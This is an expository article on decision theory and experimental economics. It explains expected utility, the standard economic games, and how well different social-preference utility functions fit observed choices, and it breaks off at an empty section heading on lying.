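# Moral motives in formal models of choice, and the limits of utility functions defined over money

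## Utility, outcomes and the games used to test selfishness

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Economists, psychologists and decision theorists use these functions to explain and predict people's choices. In many of their models, utility depends only on money. Yet for decades, people in experiments have given money to strangers, turned money down and cooperated at their own expense, even when they played only once and anonymously. Researchers first tried to explain these choices by letting utility depend on other people's money too. Later they added moral considerations that can't be expressed as amounts of money.

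### Preference, utility and outcome

In decision theory, the word "preference" has a narrow meaning. According to Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), a person prefers act f to act g if they would take f when those were the only two acts available. Savage admitted that this test is imperfect, because someone who regards two acts as equivalent will still take one of them. To address this, he imagined adding a tiny bonus to one act and seeing whether the choice follows the bonus. He wanted to determine preferences from decisions rather than introspection. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, instead treats utility as the achievement of a person's goals, including altruistic ones, and holds that asking people to judge states of affairs measures those goals better than watching them choose. On that view, a conflict between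 goals and choices is a sign that the choice was a mistake. This possibility is important when someone suggests that subjects in an experiment did not understand what they were doing.

Numbers can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences meet two conditions. Given any two acts, the person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. And if the person likes act f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, they must like f at least as much as h.

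Savage used an omelet to introduce states, acts and outcomes, which are needed to describe choice under uncertainty. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. "Good" and "rotten" are states of the world, and what the cook ends up with is a consequence, more commonly called an outcome. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that the cook assigns a utility of 10 to a six-egg omelet, 9 to a six-egg omelet plus a saucer to wash, 6 to a five-egg omelet plus a saucer to wash, and 0 to five ruined eggs and no omelet. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has an expected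 utility of 10p, and using the saucer has an expected utility of 9p + 6(1 − p). The bowl has a higher expected utility than the saucer only when p is greater than 6/7.

Two theorems show how such numbers could be derived from a person's rankings. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944) considers a person who ranks lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. A derivation added to the second edition in 1947 shows that if the ranking meets a few axioms, each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The axioms require the ordering just described, a continuity condition, and a condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion never reverses their ranking. The utilities are unique once a zero and a unit are fixed, as with temperature. Savage did not assume known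 probabilities. He used a person's ranking of acts to derive both the utilities and the probabilities that the person implicitly assigns to the states.

Neither proof depends on what the outcomes are. Savage defined a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person", and his examples include money, life, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. So an analyst who fills in the outcomes with sums of money has added an assumption that the theorems do not supply. (The same breadth raises the worry that a theory which admits anything as an outcome may rule nothing out.)

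Savage identified an act with its outcomes, so he treated two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state as the same act. If we add the assumption that outcomes are only sums of money, telling a lie and telling the truth become the same act whenever they pay the same in every state.

### Three claims about utility

Arguments about "rational" or "selfish" economic agents often run together three claims that are worth keeping apart.

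The maximization claim is that people choose as if they were maximizing some utility function, which need not be defined over money. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* gives the standard version in economics, in which a rational agent maximizes her subjective expected utility and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

The money-only claim is that utility depends only on amounts of money, whether the person's own or other people's. A utility function that fits this claim is a monetary-payoff utility function.

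The own-money claim is that utility depends only on the money the chooser gets. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) call behaviour that fits this claim "material opportunism".

The own-money claim implies the money-only claim, but not the reverse, and the maximization claim implies neither. Suppose someone with $10 gives $5 to a stranger. If the gift wasn't a mistake, the own-money claim is false of that person. The money-only and maximization claims could still be true, because the giver may also value the stranger's dollars.

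In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) use "outcome-based" for preferences that depend only on who is involved and how much money each person gets. The term nearly always has this meaning in this literature, which can be confusing because an outcome in Savage's sense is much broader.

The maximization claim has critics too. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) cited three decades of research in which people often violated Savage's postulates, and argued that even the case for expected utility as an ideal of rational choice relies on assumptions that the evidence has refuted. Capraro and colleagues raise a separate objection, which concerns what utility depends on. They argue that as long as utility depended on money alone, many of the experimental results would remain unexplained even if people followed some other decision rule, such as minimizing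 regret or choosing the act with the best worst case.

Economists put only money into the utility function largely for practical reasons. An experimenter can observe money, divide it into small units and pay it out at the end of a session, and can safely assume that nearly everyone would rather have more of it, but cannot hand out guilt or self-respect in measured amounts. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, note that researchers pay subjects so that their decisions have real consequences, and that stickers may work better with children. They also define selfishness by monetary payoffs and acknowledge that this leaves something out, since a person who gives money away to lift a bad mood is unselfish in monetary terms but perhaps selfish in a wider sense.

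Capraro and colleagues point out that an experimental "game" is, strictly speaking, not yet a game in the theorist's sense, because the experimenter sets only the money that follows from each combination of choices, not the players' utilities. Predicting what players will do therefore requires an assumption about their utilities. Assuming that they care only about their own money usually gives a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

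### The rules of the games

In most of the relevant experiments, subjects play once, with a partner they cannot identify. This removes two selfish reasons to be generous, the hope of repayment and the fear of a bad reputation.

The simplest design is the dictator game. The experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum E, and the dictator chooses how much of it, g, to give to a recipient, who makes no decision. The dictator ends with E − g and the recipient with g. A dictator who cares only about his or her own money gives nothing.

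In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a sum p into x for the proposer and y for the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive these amounts; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the money they receive accepts any positive y, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount. This prediction does not follow from game theory alone, because any split can be an equilibrium if the responder threatens to refuse anything less. It also requires dismissing such threats on the grounds that carrying one out would cost the responder money. Some experimenters use a simultaneous version, in which the responder states a minimum acceptable offer without having seen the proposal.

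The trust game lets the second player return a favour. An investor with an endowment E sends an amount s to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies s by m > 1, and the trustee sends back any amount r. The investor finishes with E − s + r and the trustee with ms − r. The trustee keeps the most money by returning nothing, so a selfish investor who expects this sends nothing. An investor who does send money may be generous or may be hoping for a profit. To separate these motives, *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* subtracts the amount a person gives in a dictator game, where nothing can come back, from the amount the same person sends in the trust game.

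Two further games are social dilemmas, in which the best choice for each person is bad for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, since T > R and P > S, but both players get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

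The public-goods game extends the problem to n players. Each has an endowment e and puts an amount c_i, between 0 and e, into a common pool. Player i's payoff is

e − c_i + a(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n), with a between 1/n and 1.

A player who puts a dollar into the pool gets back only *a* dollars, which is less than one, so contributing nothing maximizes the player's own money. But the group receives *na* dollars in total from the same contribution, which is more than one. With four players, *e* = 10 and *a* = 0.5, everyone gets 20 if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes. A single free rider among three full contributors gets 25, and a single full contributor among three free riders gets 5.

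In the trade-off game, one person chooses between two allocations of money among three people, including the chooser. One allocation gives all three the same amount. The other gives a larger total but divides it unequally. A chooser who cares only about their own money prefers one allocation only if their own share differs between the two. For example, they would be indifferent between 10 for each person and 10 for themselves with 25 and 5 for the others.

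The last two designs are about honesty. In the sender-receiver game, only the sender knows how much each of two options, A and B, would pay the two players. The sender names one option as the better one for the receiver, who then chooses between them. Suppose A pays the sender 5 and the receiver 6, while B pays the sender 6 and the receiver 5. A sender who cares only about their own money and expects the receiver to believe the message will lie and name B.

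The die-under-cup task needs no second player. A subject rolls a die in private, reports a number, and is paid according to the report. Someone who cares only about their own money will report the best-paid number whatever came up. The experimenter cannot catch any individual liar, but an honest group would report each face about one time in six, so the experimenter can estimate how many people lied from the overall pattern of reports. Researchers designed both tasks to test whether people care about the truth of a statement apart from the money it brings.

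Capraro and Perc distinguish between purely unselfish choices, which bring the chooser no monetary gain whatever the other player does, and strategically unselfish choices, which may earn the chooser money if they correctly predict the other player's response. The purely unselfish choices include a dictator's gift, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a trustee's repayment and a responder's rejection. An investor's transfer and a proposer's generous offer can be strategic. Only the purely unselfish choices count directly against the claim that people care only about their own money.

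### What people do when money is at stake

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 dictator game experiments found that dictators gave away an average of 28.3% of their endowment, a figure that Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez (2016) use as a benchmark for their own data in *Gender differences in altruism*. Gifts cluster at nothing and exactly half, so few people give close to the average, which mostly reflects a mixture of people who keep everything and people who share equally. Engel's results have held up fairly well. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one re-analysis, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), which found the meta-analysis robust except in its treatment of experiments that also let dictators take money.

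In the first ultimatum experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), proposers divided 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37% of the sum, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half, but responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. With experience, proposers moved somewhat closer to the prediction for people who care only about their own money, but their offers remained far above it.

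The many experiments since then show the same pattern more clearly. According to Güth and Kocher, offers in the standard game average around 40 to 50% of the sum, and responders almost always accept these. They accept smaller offers less often, and almost never accept offers below 20%. Given such responders, a proposer earns the most money by offering 40 or 50%, so a generous offer is weak evidence of generosity. It is still some evidence, since several researchers have found proposers offering more than they believed necessary. Rejections are harder to explain as selfish, because a responder who refuses 20% of the sum gives up that money to leave the proposer with nothing.

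Offers also depend on how participants get the money. Most experimenters hand it out as a windfall, and Güth and Kocher think this is why the exact equal split is so popular. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles in the 1980s, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Equal splits nearly disappeared, and responders got about a third of the money, which is still far more than the smallest positive amount.

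Capraro and colleagues count it among the established regularities that a significant number of people also cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and contribute in the one-shot public-goods game. The first comprehensive experimental work on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma dates from 1965. A player in these games earns more by defecting whether the others cooperate or defect, so no belief about the other players can make cooperating the way to earn more money.

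A dictator's gift leaves the total amount of money unchanged, a contribution to a public good raises it, and a rejection in the ultimatum game destroys it. This is why Güth and Kocher regard the ultimatum results as the more fundamental challenge. A wish for efficiency, or a larger total, could explain cooperation in a social dilemma, but not a responder's choice to destroy money. They add that the results count against material opportunism but not necessarily against rationality in a broader sense, which can include emotions and concern for others.

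### Whether givers are merely confused

Someone could accept all these figures and still maintain that people care only about their own money. Some subjects may not have read the instructions, may have misjudged which choice paid best, or may have clicked at random, in which case their choices would not show what they preferred.

Many people give money away in the dictator game even when they know that keeping it all would earn them the most. *Gender differences in altruism on Mechanical Turk* (Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez, 2018) pooled the choices of 3,583 dictators from experiments run between 2013 and 2017. The dictators were US residents working on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and all of them had correctly identified which choice would earn the dictator the most and which would earn the recipient the most. On average they gave away 30.8% of the money. Among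 men, 45.7% gave nothing and 36.1% gave half; among women, 31.2% gave nothing and 49.4% gave half. Overall, roughly six in ten dictators gave something.

Some subjects do misunderstand the game. In one of the pooled experiments, which Brañas-Garza and colleagues described in 2016, the computer randomly assigned subjects to be dictators or receivers and excluded any dictator who failed a question. This left 456 dictators and 530 receivers, so about one in seven of the original dictators may have been excluded. Those who remained still gave 27.3% on average. If confusion were producing the gifts, excluding the confused subjects should have removed most of the giving.

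One weakness of this evidence is that the endowments were only 10 or 20 cents, so giving cost little. Another is that asking about the recipient's earnings may prompt people to think about the recipient. Neither seems serious enough to save the claim that people care only about their own money, because the average share given is so close to the 28.3% that Engel found across hundreds of laboratory experiments.

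Güth and Kocher answer the same objection for the ultimatum game. If people make mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them less money, responders should accidentally reject low offers more often than high ones, and they do reject low offers more often. But Güth and Kocher argue that such mistakes cannot explain the very high rate at which responders reject unfair but still substantial offers.

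The public-goods game takes more arithmetic than either of these, so confusion is a more plausible explanation for at least some of the contributions. Confusion is least plausible in the dictator game, where a player who wants the most money only has to understand that keeping a dollar leaves them with a dollar more than giving it away.

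## Caring about other people's money

One way to explain gifts in the dictator game is to let utility depend on other people's money as well as one's own. Economists call these social preferences and have proposed a series of formulas for them, several of which were intended to fix a fault in an earlier one.

### Taxes, gifts and warm glow

Economists first worked on this problem by studying gifts to public goods, such as a hospital that anyone can use. In their early models, a person spends x on private consumption and gives g to the public good, and utility depends only on x and on G, the total that everyone gives.

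These models have the odd implication that taxes for a public good should crowd out private gifts dollar for dollar. Suppose someone with $100 gives $20 to a hospital that receives $220 in all. The government then taxes this donor $5 and passes the money to the hospital. If the donor cuts the gift to $15, the donor still has $80 for private consumption and the hospital still receives $220. The donor liked that combination best before the tax, and the tax has added no new ones, so the donor should make the cut. Capraro and colleagues cite two studies by Abrams and Schmitz, from 1978 and 1984, in which actual giving did not follow this prediction.

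In 1990 James Andreoni repaired the model by adding the donor's own gift as a third input, making utility u(x, G, g). The extra term stands for "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself. A donor who cuts the gift from $20 to $15 now loses some warm glow, even though the hospital has as much money as before, so the donor has a reason to cut the gift by less than $5.

Capraro and colleagues classify warm glow as outcome-based because all three of its inputs are amounts of money. This stretches the term a little, since a donor who gives $20 and a donor who pays $5 in tax and gives $15 leave everyone with the same money but have different utilities. A more practical limitation is that the model needs a public good to give to, and it is not obvious how to describe the ultimatum game or the trade-off game in those terms.

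### Altruism and spite

The simplest function that applies to any division of money is one that Capraro and colleagues credit to John Ledyard (1995):

u_i = x_i + w_i · (the sum of everyone else's money)

Here x_i is person i's own money and w_i is the weight that i puts on a dollar for someone else. A selfish person has a weight of zero, an altruist has a positive weight and a spiteful person has a negative one. In the public-goods game with four players, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player. The contributor loses 50 cents on each dollar and the other three gain $1.50 between them, so anyone with a weight above 1/3 contributes. A spiteful responder in the ultimatum game can also prefer to reject an offer. With a weight of −0.25, a responder offered $2 out of $10 gets a utility of 2 − 0.25 × 8 = 0 from accepting, the same as from rejecting, and so rejects anything less.

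The weight each person puts on other people's money has a fixed sign, so the model can't explain someone who gives money in the dictator game but rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game. That person would need a positive weight in the first game and a negative weight in the second. In 1998, David Levine also found a quantitative problem. We can estimate how common spite is from the rate at which responders reject offers, and because proposers come from the same population, we can then calculate what they should offer. Proposers actually offer substantially less.

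Levine's solution was to let the weight on another person's money depend on what that person is like:

u_i = x_i + Σ_j [(w_i + λw_j)/(1 + λ)] · x_j, summed over everyone except i, with λ between 0 and 1

If λ is zero, this is Ledyard's function. If λ is 0.5, a mild altruist with w = 0.2 puts a weight of 0.3 on the money of someone with w = 0.5, but a weight of −0.1 on the money of someone with w = −0.7. The same person can be kind to one partner and spiteful to another. Levine showed that the function fits the results of several games quite well, including the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. However, it requires players to know or guess a stranger's character. A responder can try to infer it from the offer, but a dictator has nothing to infer it from, because the recipient never makes a choice.

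### Disliking unequal payoffs

A year later, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a function that does not require any guesses about character. They wanted to explain why people reject unfair offers in bargaining but accept very uneven divisions in competitive markets. Their answer was that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others:

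u_i = x_i − [α_i/(n − 1)] · Σ_j max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β_i/(n − 1)] · Σ_j max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The first sum adds up how far i is behind the other players, and the second how far i is ahead of them. So α measures how much i dislikes having less than others, and β how much i dislikes having more. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the importance of inequality from depending on the size of the group. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over another person, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible.

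Suppose two people play the ultimatum game for $10. A responder who accepts an offer s below 5 is behind by 10 − 2s, so accepting gives a utility of s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts only if s is at least

10α/(1 + 2α).

This minimum is $2.50 when α is 0.5, $3.33 when α is 1 and $4.44 when α is 4. It never reaches $5, however large α is. A responder offered $5 or more always accepts, because β is below 1 and so the responder prefers having more than the proposer to both getting nothing.

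In the dictator game, a dictator who gives away g dollars of $10, where g is at most 5, has a utility of 10 − g − β(10 − 2g). Each extra dollar given changes this by 2β − 1, so the dictator keeps everything if β is below one half and gives $5 if it is above. A dictator with β of exactly one half is indifferent between all amounts from $0 to $5, so the function cannot explain why anyone would prefer to give $2 or $3.

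Many people do give something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt cite one experiment in which about 60% of dictators did so and another in which about 20% did. They admit that these data refute the prediction and suggest that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster than the lead. As a made-up example, if the penalty is 0.05 times the square of the lead, the dictator's best gift is $2.50. This change accounts for intermediate gifts but makes the function less simple.

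The model does better with markets. In an experiment Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed to make the best offer to one responder. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting the whole sum. Fair-minded proposers can't prevent this, because someone else will make a high offer, and a proposer who holds back is only more likely to end up with nothing. Something similar happens when several responders compete for one proposer's offer. Refusing a tiny share punishes the proposer only if all the other responders refuse it too. So people who care a lot about equality can behave as if they were selfish, and Fehr and Schmidt did not have to assume that markets change what people want.

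Fehr and Schmidt also tested whether numbers from one game could predict behavior in others. They used the results of ultimatum games to choose a rough distribution of α and β, in which 30% of people do not mind being behind and 40% have a β of 0.6. They then applied it to a four-player public-goods game that returns 50 cents to each player for every dollar contributed. A player contributes in this game only if β is above one half, and one player below that level is enough to make the others stop. The chance that all four players are above it is 0.4 to the fourth power, or 2.6%, so almost nobody should contribute. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. When players could pay to punish free riders, the same distribution implied that about 61% of groups could sustain full cooperation, and roughly 80% of subjects in the one available experiment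 cooperated fully. Fehr and Schmidt called this test "rather crude", which seems right, because the model correctly predicts that punishment increases cooperation but misses about a quarter of the people in the game without it.

### Caring about one's share

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a related model in 2000. In it, utility depends on a person's own money and on that person's share of the total:

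u_i = f_i(x_i, q_i), where q_i is x_i divided by everyone's money combined, or 1/n if there is no money

Utility rises with money if the share stays the same, and for a given amount of money it is highest when the share is 1/n. It falls on either side of 1/n along a curve rather than a straight line, so the model allows a dictator to give something between nothing and half. The model also explains rejections, since a responder who refuses 10% of the sum moves from a share that is too small to one that counts as equal.

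The two models of inequality aversion differ once there are three people. Suppose one division gives everyone $10, and another gives the chooser $10, the second person $20 and the third nothing. The chooser has $10 and a third of the total either way, so Bolton and Ockenfels's function assigns both divisions the same utility. Fehr and Schmidt's function ranks the equal division higher, because the unequal one puts the chooser $10 behind the second person and $10 ahead of the third.

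Neither model can explain why someone would pay to make inequality worse. Capraro and colleagues note that, soon after the models appeared, several economists saw people do this when it raised the total amount of money. This led researchers to run experiments that varied the cost of giving, and to look for the function that best matched people's choices.

### Estimating the function from choices

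In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students make a series of dictator choices in which they divided tokens that could be worth different amounts to the two players. If a token was worth one point to the dictator and two to the recipient, giving the recipient a point cost the dictator half a point. This price of giving ranged from 1/3 to 3 in the first four sessions, and a fifth session added prices of 0.25 and 4.

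The experimenters first checked whether the choices were consistent enough for any utility function to describe them. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, rules out certain cycles of choices. For example, if someone chooses division A when B was available, they should not choose B on another occasion when A was available with money to spare. Eighteen students broke this axiom or a stricter version of it, but only three did so by more than a small margin. By comparison, 78% of simulated subjects who chose at random broke the axioms with the eight choices of the first four sessions, and 95% with the eleven choices of the fifth. At least in this setting, giving follows stable preferences and responds to prices much as shopping does.

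The students' preferences differed widely. Some 22.7% kept everything at every price, 14.2% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6.2% gave the tokens to whichever player would get more out of them, so as to make the total as large as possible. To describe the remaining 57%, Andreoni and Miller sorted them by which of these three patterns they came closest to and estimated a function for each group:

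u = [k·x^r + (1 − k)·y^r]^(1/r)

Here x is the dictator's money and y the recipient's. A higher k means more weight on the dictator's own money. The exponent r describes how willing the dictator is to trade one person's money for the other's. At r = 1, only the weighted total matters. As r falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller payoff matters. The last two columns of the table give the share of tokens a dictator would give away under each estimated function.

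| Group | k | r | Given at a price of 1 | Given at a price of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 5% | 32% |
| Nearly equalizing | 0.654 | −0.350 | 38% | 30% |
| Nearly total-maximizing | 0.576 | 0.669 | 28% | 87% |

When giving becomes cheap, people who want to raise the total payoff give away most of their tokens, while people who want equal payoffs give fewer than before because each token is now worth more to the recipient. A standard dictator game fixes the price of giving at 1, so it shows only one point on each group's curve of giving against price.

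Andreoni and Miller then used the estimates to predict behaviour in other experiments. For a prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, the estimates implied that between 6% and 22% of players would cooperate, and about 20% had done so. The predictions also roughly matched contributions in the first round of public-goods games, though by the last round people gave less than predicted.

Their function never puts a negative weight on the recipient's money, so it cannot account for rejections in the ultimatum game. Knowing this, they gave 34 of the students further choices that let a student shrink both players' payoffs together. Eight did so at least once, mostly when the other player was far ahead.

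### How much each model fits

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), put most of these ideas into one formula, so that the choice between theories became a question about the values of two numbers. For two players, utility is

(1 − ρ) · own money + ρ · the other's money, for a person who is ahead

(1 − σ) · own money + σ · the other's money, for a person who is behind

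If both weights are zero, the person is selfish. If the weights are equal, the function is Ledyard's altruism or spite on a different scale. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's function. Charness and Rabin favoured what they called social-welfare preferences, where both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. People with these preferences always like others to have more money, and usually care more about those who have less than they do.

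With more than two people, their function is a weighted average of the chooser's own money and a measure of social welfare. That measure is itself a weighted average of the smallest payoff and the total. In the trade-off game, the chooser gets $10 either way and decides whether the other two people get $10 each or $25 and $5. Equal division raises the minimum by $5 but lowers the total by $10, so a chooser with these preferences picks it only if the minimum has more than two thirds of the weight in the measure of social welfare.

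Their experiments in Barcelona and Berkeley included 29 games and 467 participants. Seven of the games were two-person dictator games, where nobody has done anything to deserve a reward or a punishment. Self-interest was consistent with 68% of the 232 choices in those games, inequity aversion with 75% and social-welfare preferences with 97%. In one of the games, the decider could take $4 for each player or accept $3.75 so that the other player would get $7.50. About half accepted the smaller amount, although it left them with less than the other player. In another game, all 36 deciders kept $2 and let the other player have $8 rather than leave both with nothing.

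The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Charness and Rabin counted a choice as consistent if any permitted values of ρ and σ could produce it, and for many choices both options met this test. When they counted only the cases in which a theory allowed a single option, the figures fell to 87% for social-welfare preferences, 64% for self-interest and 46% for inequity aversion. When they estimated one pair of weights for the second mover or sole decider across all the two-player games, ρ was 0.42 and σ was almost exactly zero. A simpler model, in which people care only about those who have less than they do, explained these choices about as well.

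Like Andreoni and Miller's function, social-welfare preferences can't explain why people reject offers in the ultimatum game, because someone who puts a positive weight on both payoffs never rejects one. To account for rejections, Charness and Rabin added a reciprocity term that lowers both weights when the other player has behaved badly.

### How common each preference is

The choice of subjects mattered a great deal. Most of the evidence against inequity aversion came from students, many of them in economics and business. In *Social Preferences*, a review of the whole literature, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind. The working-paper version (Fehr and Charness 2023) compares student samples with samples of the general population. The studies in the table below all use a test by Rudolf Kerschbamer, in which subjects repeatedly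 choose between an equal division and an unequal one that puts them either ahead or behind.

| Preference | Five student samples | Four general-population samples |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Inequality averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Spiteful or envious | 2–10% | 8–14% |

Inequality aversion is rare among students but often the most common type outside universities. An experimenter who tests only students will probably conclude, as some did, that hardly anyone has it. Figures for the general population also vary a lot, with 23% of a Danish sample inequality averse compared with 65% of a German one. A second survey of the German panel two years later gave 68%, so the difference between the countries is unlikely to be noise. Three further studies in Denmark and Switzerland used an algorithm to find the groups instead of defining them beforehand.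 In these, 37% to 51% of people were inequality averse, 30% to 34% altruistic and 15% to 33% mainly selfish.

Around four in ten online dictators give nothing, yet as few as 5% of people are selfish by Kerschbamer's test. The figures differ because a dictator who gives a dollar loses a dollar, while the test includes choices where helping or hurting someone costs very little. People who would never give away half their money can still count as altruistic if they help when it is cheap.

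Fehr and Charness also report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) of 297 estimates from 41 articles. The average subject disliked both being behind (α, in Fehr and Schmidt's notation, averaged 0.43) and being ahead (β averaged 0.34). In dictator experiments alone, though, α averaged 0.27 and β 0.39, contrary to the assumption that people mind being behind more. In games where players respond to each other, α rose to 0.73 and β fell to 0.21. If these numbers described only a taste for certain divisions of money, they should not change so much with the type of game. Fehr and Charness suggest that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents.

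All of these models take an equal split as the fair one, which is reasonable when strangers divide a windfall. When people have earned the money, many of them no longer see it that way. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) had subjects invest money at a high or low rate of return that was assigned by luck, and then divide what two of them had produced together. Their utility function replaces the equal split with whatever the person considers a fair share:

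u = y − γ(y − fX)²/(2X)

Here X is the joint product, y is what the person takes, f is the share they consider fair and γ is how much they care about fairness. Roughly four in ten subjects treated an equal split as fair, another four in ten wanted shares in proportion to what each had invested, and fewer than two in ten wanted each person to keep what their investment had produced, luck included. As Fehr and Charness point out, someone who refuses to share may care about fairness and think sharing would be unfair. Because f can depend on who invested what, this function requires more information than the final amounts of money.

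### The same person in different games

The best argument for social preferences is that they explain many kinds of behavior with few parameters. With two numbers per person, Fehr and Schmidt could account for gifts, rejections, free riding, punishment and harsh market prices, which had seemed to need separate explanations. If the two numbers describe something real about a person, then measuring them in one game should make it possible to predict what that person does in the next. Fehr and Schmidt proposed this test, but they compared different groups of subjects, so they could show only that the overall pattern of choices was compatible with the model.

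In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested inequality aversion by having the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a public-goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. The model predicted the overall results with some success but did less well with individuals. It seemed to capture a different motive in each game, and a person who had one of these motives strongly did not usually have the others.

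In *Econographics*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2023) found a similar separation with a broader set of measures. According to Capraro and colleagues, eight standard measures of concern for others fell into three groups, corresponding to altruistic giving, punishment and inequity aversion. The three were virtually unrelated across people, so a person's generosity hardly helps predict whether they will pay to punish or choose equal payoffs. Careless answers would not sort eight measures into three sensible groups, though they can weaken a correlation.

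This is a serious problem for Fehr and Schmidt's model. In that model, the same α makes a person reject low offers and dislike being behind in general, so punishment and inequity aversion ought to go together. Capraro and colleagues consider the result inconsistent with any outcome-based social preferences. That may be too strong, because a function with a separate parameter for each motive could probably reproduce the result. But such a function would need a new parameter for nearly every kind of behaviour, and it would no longer predict behaviour in one game from behaviour in another.

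## When the money is the same and choices still differ

Whenever one formula for social preferences failed, economists could propose another. But some experiments produced results that conflict with every utility function defined over money, so another formula of that kind cannot explain them.

### The same-payoff test

Suppose a person chooses between options A and B in two situations, and each option pays each person involved the same amount in both situations. If utility depends only on those amounts, each option also has the same utility in both, so someone who prefers A to B in the first situation must prefer it in the second. If they choose A in one and B in the other, and were not indifferent, then no fixed function of money describes their choices.

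A related test adds a third option. Suppose someone chooses A over B, but switches to B once C becomes available. The person should choose C if it is better than both, but its presence should not change which of A and B is better. A person's choices are menu dependent when adding or removing one option changes how they rank two others.

If the same person faces both situations, the first choice may influence the second, so most experimenters randomly assign each person to just one. If everyone had a fixed utility function over money, roughly the same share of each group would choose A. If 70% choose A in one group and 50% in the other, then, sampling error aside, at least 20% of people would choose differently in the two situations, though the experimenter can't tell which people.

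Changing the decision rule does not help much. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each state of the world, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In a dictator game, each gift leads to exactly one division of the money. That division is the gift's worst case, and the gift's regret is how far its utility falls short of the best gift's. Both rules therefore pick the gift with the highest utility, as a utility maximizer would.

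Under uncertainty, minimax regret can be menu dependent. Suppose bet f pays $4 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while bet g pays nothing on heads and $3 on tails. The largest regret is 3 for f and 4 for g, so the rule picks f. Now add bet h, which loses $10 on heads and pays $8 on tails. The largest regrets become 8 for f, 5 for g and 14 for h, so the rule picks g. This reversal can't happen when each option has a single known outcome, because a new option then adds the same amount of regret to all the old ones and leaves their order unchanged. Dictators face such options, as do responders who have already seen their offer. In games where players are uncertain about each other, maximin and minimax regret use only the table of payoffs, so renaming the game would not change what either rule picks.

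### What the proposer could have offered

The first major challenge of this kind came from the ultimatum game. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let the proposer choose between an 8-2 split (8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder) and one alternative, which was 5-5 in one version and 10-0 in another. Responders rejected the 8-2 split more often when the alternative was 5-5 than when it was 10-0.

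A responder facing 8-2 has the same choice in both versions. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, accepting has a utility of 2 − 6α, so the responder accepts if α is below one third. The offer that the proposer did not make does not affect this calculation. It does not affect Bolton and Ockenfels's function either, since the responder's share is a fifth in both versions.

The obvious explanation is that responders infer the proposer's character from the offer. A proposer who passes up 5-5 looks greedy, while one who passes up 10-0 has been as generous as the rules allow. Levine's function, which takes the other person's character into account, and Charness and Rabin's reciprocity term can both reproduce the result this way. Both need information about the proposer that the final payoffs do not contain.

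Falk and colleagues concluded only that models of equity over payoffs cannot *fully* capture this kind of punishment. They were right not to claim more, because a dislike of unequal payoffs may still explain some of the rejections. Capraro and Perc list two conceptual replications, including one by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), so the finding does not depend on a single experiment.

### Lies and truths that pay the same

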